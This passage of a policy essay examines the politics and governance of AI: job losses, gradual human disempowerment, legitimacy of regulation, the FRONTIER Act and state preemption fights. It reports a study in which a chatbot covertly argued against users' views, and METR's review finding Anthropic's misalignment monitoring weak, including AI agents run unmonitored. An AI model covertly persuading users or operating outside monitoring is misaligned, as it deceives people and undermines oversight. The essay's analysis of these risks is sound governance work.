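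Chakravorti's better argument is that the exposed workers write well, analyse data and "know their congressman's phone number". College graduates also vote more than other people. But this describes the workers forecast to be at risk better than those with measurable losses today. The latter are mostly in their early twenties, and young Americans vote less than older ones. Some are customer service agents without a professional network. Most lost out because a company didn't hire them, so they have no former colleagues to organise with.

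Workers exposed to AI may matter most in primaries. In the Manhattan primary that Alex Bores lost, candidates competed for voters who care about AI, although the issue was safety more than jobs.

No large party has taken up the cause of people who lose from AI, either. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for discussion of AI and work. Even in 2026, less than 1 per cent of speeches discussed it. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 per cent were to encourage or invest in AI, 21.8 per cent to regulate or restrict it, 20.6 per cent to train workers, and only 2.3 per cent to compensate people who lose from it. Radical-right parties, which gained votes from workers threatened by robots, mostly joined the mainstream right in promoting AI. The radical left pushed hardest to restrict it.

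Few people have lost their jobs to AI, so it is early to expect much talk of compensation. The American parties are also split internally. In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Saunders (2026) sets Bernie Sanders, who wants to protect workers from displacement, against Democrats close to the technology industry, and Republicans such as Josh Hawley against their party's technology investors. He thinks this divides politicians and donors more clearly than voters, who rank AI well below inflation. A split party could move either way. The major parties absorbed the Populists' demands, but they could do the same with AI only if there were a set of demands to absorb.

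### If governments need fewer people

All these comparisons assume that governments will keep needing the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that advanced AI could change that. Governments tax people's wages, and they need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Firms need staff who can strike and customers who can stop buying. If AI systems did most of the work, elections might continue while governments found it much easier to ignore the public. The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can listen to its citizens less because it depends less on their taxes.

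This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Companies would replace workers, and governments would replace soldiers and officials, to keep up with their rivals. The effects could reinforce one another, since companies that gain from replacing people would have more money to spend on politics.

American history only partly supports the premise that governments listen to people because they need them. The federal government of the mid-1890s had no lasting income tax and an army of fewer than 30,000, which was still large enough to help break the Pullman strike. It needed little from most citizens directly, yet it held competitive elections, and later governments gave farmers much of what they had asked for. During the 1890s, southern states were also taking the vote away from Black farm workers, even though southern landowners depended on their labor.

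The evidence on oil states is also mixed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. But oil states still need people to run their police and ministries, so they are only a partial test of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues rightly point out that nobody has yet seen a society that doesn't depend on people in this way.

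They also assume that AI will eventually do most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. Continued progress looks more likely in the technology than in its use, since AI has kept improving quickly while measured job losses remain small. Kishtainy cites the economist William Nordhaus, who tested for signs that machines were about to take over the economy and found that most of the conditions were far from being met. Much work is physical, such as cutting hair or calming a toddler. Digital Planet considers 38 per cent of American workers safe from AI, but they have the country's lowest-paid jobs.

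A small number of workers can have a lot of leverage if the rest of the work depends on them. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of a company's work and people do the rest. A strike would stop only a tenth of the output if the people's work is separate from the AI's, but all of it if their work includes keeping the data centre's power on. Railway workers had this kind of power in 1877 and 1894, and the government sent troops because of it. Most office workers don't have it, and those whose tasks AI can do lose leverage every year.

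#### Voting, ownership and human demand

The best counterargument to Kulveit and colleagues is that the right to vote doesn't depend on having a job. Retired Americans can't strike, and most pay little tax on wages, yet politicians in both parties are afraid to cut their pensions. Union Army veterans had similar influence in the 1890s. A large group of unemployed voters could have it too, if they agreed on what to ask for.

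But votes matter only if officials carry out the result. In 1877 some militiamen sympathised with the strikers they were sent to control. A government with automated police and soldiers would not have to worry about such sympathy. Voting rights therefore protect people well against gradual neglect in an established democracy, but less well against leaders who ignore an election.

Shares in AI companies, or a part of their profits, could replace the public's lost wages. Bores has proposed an "AI dividend". Kulveit and colleagues accept that such schemes could keep people comfortable, but people could still lose control. In the 1920s, utility companies sold shares to customers partly to win their votes, but gave them almost no say in the business. Money may not be enough either. Jacobs found that a fifth of workers would refuse to leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent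 of their pay.

The weakest reply, taken alone, is that companies need human customers. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, but people who lose their wages also lose their spending power unless they have income from assets or the government. Demand can therefore protect people only if voting or ownership has already protected their incomes.

These replies suggest that people have the most leverage while employers and governments still need them, but at that stage few have lost anything and the danger is easy to dismiss.

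### Less time to organise

Farmers had decades to build political leverage. The Hepburn Act came thirty-nine years after the founding of the Grange, and the movement built and lost several organisations in that time. Kishtainy describes an even slower adjustment in Britain's industrial revolution, when real wages stagnated for decades while output per worker rose, and most workers couldn't vote. Wages began to keep up only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

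Digital Planet's forecast covers two to five years, or one to three congressional elections. A quarter of American workplaces already use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, which is 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. If losses came that quickly, unions and parties would have little time to agree on demands, and AI might also have reached the new occupations of workers who had retrained.

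People can also organise faster now, as opponents of data centres have done without a national society like the Grange. A sudden shock can make government act quickly too. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority within three months of Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration in 1933, but George Norris already had a plan for it. Chueri and Törnberg's count of parliamentary speeches suggests that politicians don't yet have a plan for people who lose their jobs to AI.

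Gradual losses may be harder to fight. If companies keep hiring fewer graduates but lay off hardly anyone, no single month may be bad enough to cause a crisis. Each new group of young people would start out a little worse off than the last, and many would blame themselves.

### Can AI change the voters' minds?

Railways and utilities paid for favourable newspaper articles, but an AI company could use its own systems to persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. A company or government with such a system could argue with millions of voters at once, at very little cost per conversation.

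In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

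The results are consistent with each other if AI persuades people mainly when they deliberately discuss a subject with it. Most people don't often talk to a chatbot about economic policy, so a hidden bias would have few chances to influence them. That would make it harder for a company to secretly turn its users against regulation. A 1-point shift could still matter in a state as close as Wisconsin if it carried over to votes, and eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using one assistant.

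Open persuasion is also limited because people have to agree to the conversation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), 1,800 people in Britain rated their interest in taking part in a political exchange, which for some would be with an AI. The average was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

People who lose from AI could also use it to persuade others. The Farmers' Alliance sent travelling lecturers to its local branches, which took years and a great deal of unpaid work. A small group of laid-off workers could now reach far more people in a week, if those people would listen. But they would have to rent the most persuasive models from the companies they were campaigning against, or use an open-weight model some months behind.

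## What would make the governance of AI legitimate?

A regulator can have every legal power it needs over an AI company and still lack the public's acceptance. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who wrote mainly about the European Union, distinguished between input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in how officials use their authority, and output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the European Union, later added the quality of the process between input and output. Here that means fair procedure, in which officials publish their rules, treat similar cases alike, give reasons and allow appeals.

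These tests can conflict. A commission might set sensible freight rates but meet in secret and have members whom voters can't remove. Shippers may tolerate it while rates are falling, but they will have little reason to trust it when it raises them. An elected commission that holds open hearings could make the same increase and probably survive, because those who lost out would know the reasons and could fight the increase at the next election.

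### How earlier arrangements did

| Arrangement | Public say | Procedure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission | Voters chose Congress but could not remove commissioners | Public complaints and hearings | Cheaper short hauls after 1887, but no clear power over rates until 1906 |
| State utility commissions | Mostly indirect, though Georgia elects its commissioners | Formal rate cases, but holding companies hid the true costs | Secure monopolies for the companies, with weak evidence of lower prices |
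| Public power | Through Congress and town councils; cooperative members elected boards | Cooperatives answered to members, but the Tennessee Valley Authority left segregation alone | Electricity for 90 per cent of the valley's farms by 1954 |
| Private self-rule (railway pools) | None for shippers | Official rates, undercut by secret rebates | Repeated rate wars |

Judges did much to improve the Commission's procedure. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a 1913 case in which the Supreme Court declined to second-guess the commissioners' economics but required fair hearings and enough evidence in a written record.

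Public power has the best results in the table, but only part of the public had a say in it. Most Black Southerners could not vote when the Authority built its dams, so "the valley" that accepted the Authority was largely white.

### Equal service and controlled prices

The simplest option for AI is the common carrier's duty of equal service. It would stop a cloud company from giving better prices to a lab it partly owns, or a company from having its AI agent hide shops that refuse to pay. Labs restrict some models for safety, and the duty could allow this. Common carriers could refuse dangerous goods, provided they refused everyone's, and a lab could likewise limit a model with strong hacking abilities to users who meet published criteria. Enforcement is a harder problem than safety. The railways' duty did little for shippers while rates stayed secret, so a duty for AI would need published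 prices too.

Utility-style price control goes further. It would make sense if customers had no alternative to one company, which has not happened with models, and Insull's formula would work badly because models change so fast. If the whole cost of supplying a model halved every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib's estimate suggests for training, a price based on year-old costs would be about 2.8 times the current cost. A regulator could index the price to fall automatically, but it would have to guess the rate of progress. A guaranteed return on plant would also reward companies for building more data centres than they need. Price control is much better suited to the electricity that data centres buy, because power stations and lines last for decades and state commissions already set the rates.

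### Licences from an expert agency

A licence would let an agency stop a dangerous model before release, instead of punishing the developer afterwards. The certificates that states required of new utilities worked in a similar way, and they mostly kept out newcomers.

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate AI developers without requiring a licence. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July 2026. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), it would require the largest developers to publish model cards (descriptions of a model and its risks), manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. The bill ties these duties to a company's size and research spending, which answers the worry about newcomers. But a spending threshold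 could miss a lab that builds a capable model cheaply, as DeepSeek did.

The bill also gives the government an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the procedure. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the government must justify its order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order. Violations cost up to $10 million each per day, and wilful ones are crimes. This procedure is much better than any the railways faced in 1887.

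Its weak point is knowledge, because officials can't prove a model is dangerous unless someone has tested it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this problem in a proposed framework under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would change very little. The Interstate Commerce Commission was similarly weak before 1906.

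Private auditors could do some of the testing, but hardly any exist. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that government must therefore do the checking itself at first and approve any private firms that later take over. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster as well as more independent. Both points seem right. An auditor with only five possible clients would have trouble being strict, because it would have to please them all to stay in business.

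### Separation and public supply

Narechania and Sitaraman favour structural separation, which would keep a company that controls one layer of the industry from competing in the layers that depend on it. Congress tried this with railways in 1906, when the Hepburn Act barred them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. The concern was that railways that owned coal mines could deny rail cars to competing mines. Three years later the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry the coal of a company whose shares it owned, which left a large loophole.

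A version for AI would have to cover shareholdings from the start, because many suppliers own parts of labs. The strongest argument against it is that the labs need the suppliers' money. If Amazon and Nvidia could not invest in OpenAI, the company might have to shrink or sell itself to a bigger rival, leaving customers with fewer models to choose from. Congress could limit the rule to voting control so suppliers could still invest. Slow enforcement is another difficulty. Regulators took until 1952 to finish the utility break-ups that Congress ordered in 1935, and few of today's AI products will still exist in seventeen years.

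Government could also supply AI, as it supplied power in the Tennessee Valley. A public service with known costs would give officials a yardstick for private prices and give universities and small firms an alternative to private providers. So far, federal plans are modest. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), the broader bill that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, includes a section on a national AI research resource.

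Competing at the frontier would be expensive. If training costs keep doubling every eight months, as Epoch AI found in 2024, a budget has to grow eightfold in two years to keep up. A government model that millions of people consult would also tempt whichever party held office to use it for its own ends. Samuel Insull made a similar argument against city power plants in 1898, and it is stronger for a product that can persuade people. A public computing service avoids most of this danger because its users choose what to run on it. The rural cooperatives suggest another safeguard, since the government lent the money but farmers elected the boards. However, AI chips won't last long enough to repay a twenty-five-year loan, whereas rural power lines did.

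### Company rules and invited reviewers

For now, the main checks on the most advanced AI models are rules that their developers write for themselves, sometimes with outside review. A company that slows down for safety while its rivals don't is tempted to break its own rules, just as members of railway pools were tempted to cheat on their agreements.

The best example of outside review comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks of its own models, which is 186 pages long according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). In October METR reviewed the part arguing that the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic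 harm, and much less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

That result is useful because a reader of Anthropic's conclusion alone would not have learned that its main support would weaken as the models improved. Companies can pick friendly reviewers, but Anthropic chose one that had already criticised it. In May, METR (2026) said the company's February report failed to support its conclusion about AI that automates research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic then let METR review the next report. The company also disclosed embarrassing episodes, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

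The procedure is still weak. METR saw examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check that judgment. Nothing obliges Anthropic to act on a bad review, or any other company to ask for one, and the public has no say at any stage. Mandatory audits would make other companies undergo review, and might partly oblige companies to act on the results. Information that would help hackers has to stay secret, but a government inspector who answers to elected officials could see it.

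Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, object to borrowing rules from older technologies, and call treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure an "analogy trap". They argue that some AI systems now make decisions and exercise power of their own. The objection has some force for AI agents, since no railway chose where to send a farmer's wheat. It matters less for rules about ownership and prices, because the common carrier's duty passed from ferries to railways since customers depended on both.

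### Washington or the states?

Whichever option governments choose, they have to settle which government is in charge. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on the grounds that fifty different sets of rules burden start-ups in particular. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order put pressure on the states. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny the states that have them part of a federal broadband fund. Finally, it called for a federal statute to pre-empt state AI laws, except those on child safety or data-centre infrastructure, so local data-centre moratoria would mostly survive.

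Colorado was the first target. Its law required companies to guard against discrimination by algorithms used in decisions such as lending, admissions and hiring, and it was the only state law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case in April, objecting that the law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states, although interference with interstate commerce was one of the order's main objections to state laws. The Commerce Department's list, due in March, had still not appeared.

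Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being. In May, before any ruling, it replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notice. The lawsuits may have hastened this, but the legislature had amended the law before. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Courts have not settled the question. In another case, a court upheld California's AI transparency law against a challenge by xAI, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge* (2026).

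Congress has not passed a statute either. A draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make the draft do more harm than good. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, also objected, calling pre-emption a non-starter, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for developers only in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

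In November, after Democrats won the House, Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, proposed making the federal rules a floor. Suppose the federal law gave developers fifteen days to report a serious incident. Under a ceiling, every state would have to accept fifteen days. Under a floor, a state could insist on three days but could not allow thirty. Harder cases would come up quickly, such as when one law requires a confidential report within a day and another a public report within a week. Someone would have to decide which protects people more, and the proposal's legitimacy would depend a good deal on who decides.

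The Wabash decision also took power from the states, but a federal railway law followed within four months, partly because both houses had already passed bills. Nearly a year after Trump's order, there is no federal law to replace the state ones. State laws remain in force, so the legal gap is smaller than the one Wabash opened. But states now legislate under threat of being sued or losing a grant, and their voters have received nothing in exchange.

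There is a good argument for national rules, because California's voters can in effect set the terms for a model that people use in all fifty states. In 1914 the Supreme Court let the Interstate Commerce Commission override railway rates inside Texas because they favoured Texan towns over Shreveport, Louisiana. But the Commission already had its own rules to apply. The state AI laws passed so far are also mild. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest bills on frontier AI failed and that the successful ones mostly copied what the industry already did. If so, the case for displacing state laws before Congress acts is weak.

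### Officials who can understand what they regulate

In August 1871 a train hit a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, killing 29 people. Investigators found that the railway had broken no law. American track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, and legislatures that met for part of the year could not keep up with timetables, brakes and thousands of freight rates. Massachusetts had set up an expert railway commission in 1869, and Congress set up a federal one in 1887.

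Caputo argues that government needs expert agencies to control a complicated technology, but that judges, legislators and voters then struggle to check them. Courts responded by requiring hearings, records and reasons, and these requirements accumulated over the years. Changing one number in a federal air-quality standard recently took three years and drew 700,000 public comments.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the protection against presidents dismissing the heads of independent agencies at will. Voters now know whom to blame for an agency's decisions, which helps on the input test. But the change is worrying for any agency that would license AI, because a president could replace officials who refused to favour a friendly company. The government has also been cutting its expert staff, while its agencies report more than 3,600 uses of AI.

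Caputo thinks AI could offer a way out of the trap. A judge or a citizens' group could ask a model to explain an agency's technical reasoning in plain language and pick out the assumptions that matter most. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests and versions. If a new version changed how a rule works in practice, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems.

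This could help in a utility case, where the filings run to thousands of pages and households can't afford experts. But AI can't reveal the prices that Georgia Power blacked out of its contract with OpenAI. Companies would also use AI to write longer filings and more comments, so the amount of material might grow as fast as the public's ability to read it.

A more serious objection is that an agency checking AI labs with a model rented from one of them would depend on a company it regulates, much as local utilities depended on engineers from the holding companies that owned them. If the model understated the risks of its maker's systems, officials who no longer had their own experts might not notice. An agency could reduce the danger by comparing several companies' models and running open-weight ones on its own machines, where no supplier can change them. Open-weight models are some months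 behind the newest systems, which matters for testing those systems but hardly matters for reading documents. The agency would still need people who could tell when all the models were wrong.

### Whose consent counts?

Railway rates in Illinois could ruin farmers in Iowa, who shipped their grain through Chicago and had no vote in Illinois. Congress could address this because both states elected members to it. The leading AI companies are based in the United States, but their models also affect people in other countries, and no elected body represents both those people and Americans.

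Foreign governments can regulate what companies sell in their countries. The European Union's AI law, for example, sets stricter rules for riskier uses. This gives Europeans some say over how businesses use AI on them, but much less over how an American lab trains a model or over an accident that crosses borders. Smaller and poorer countries have even less say, because companies can more easily do without their customers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies and leave the rest of the world to separate study.

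Scharpf thought the European Union had to depend heavily on results for its legitimacy, because its citizens did not see themselves as a single people. This is even more true of American AI policy for people outside the United States. But results are a poor basis for accepting a risk of catastrophe, since nobody can judge them until it is too late. Fair procedure is a more realistic basis. The United States could share incident reports and test results with other governments, and hear their objections before it allowed a risky release, though this would fall well short of consent.

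Some Americans also think they never agreed to the risk. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

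The plaintiffs are asking a judge to decide something that would affect the whole world. A judge could easily tell them to take the matter to the voters, as Chief Justice Waite told the railways in 1877. The plaintiffs can reply that an elected legislature wrote the laws they rely on, and that Congress has had years to write better ones. The FRONTIER Act would not necessarily end such suits, because it would leave generally applicable state laws in force.
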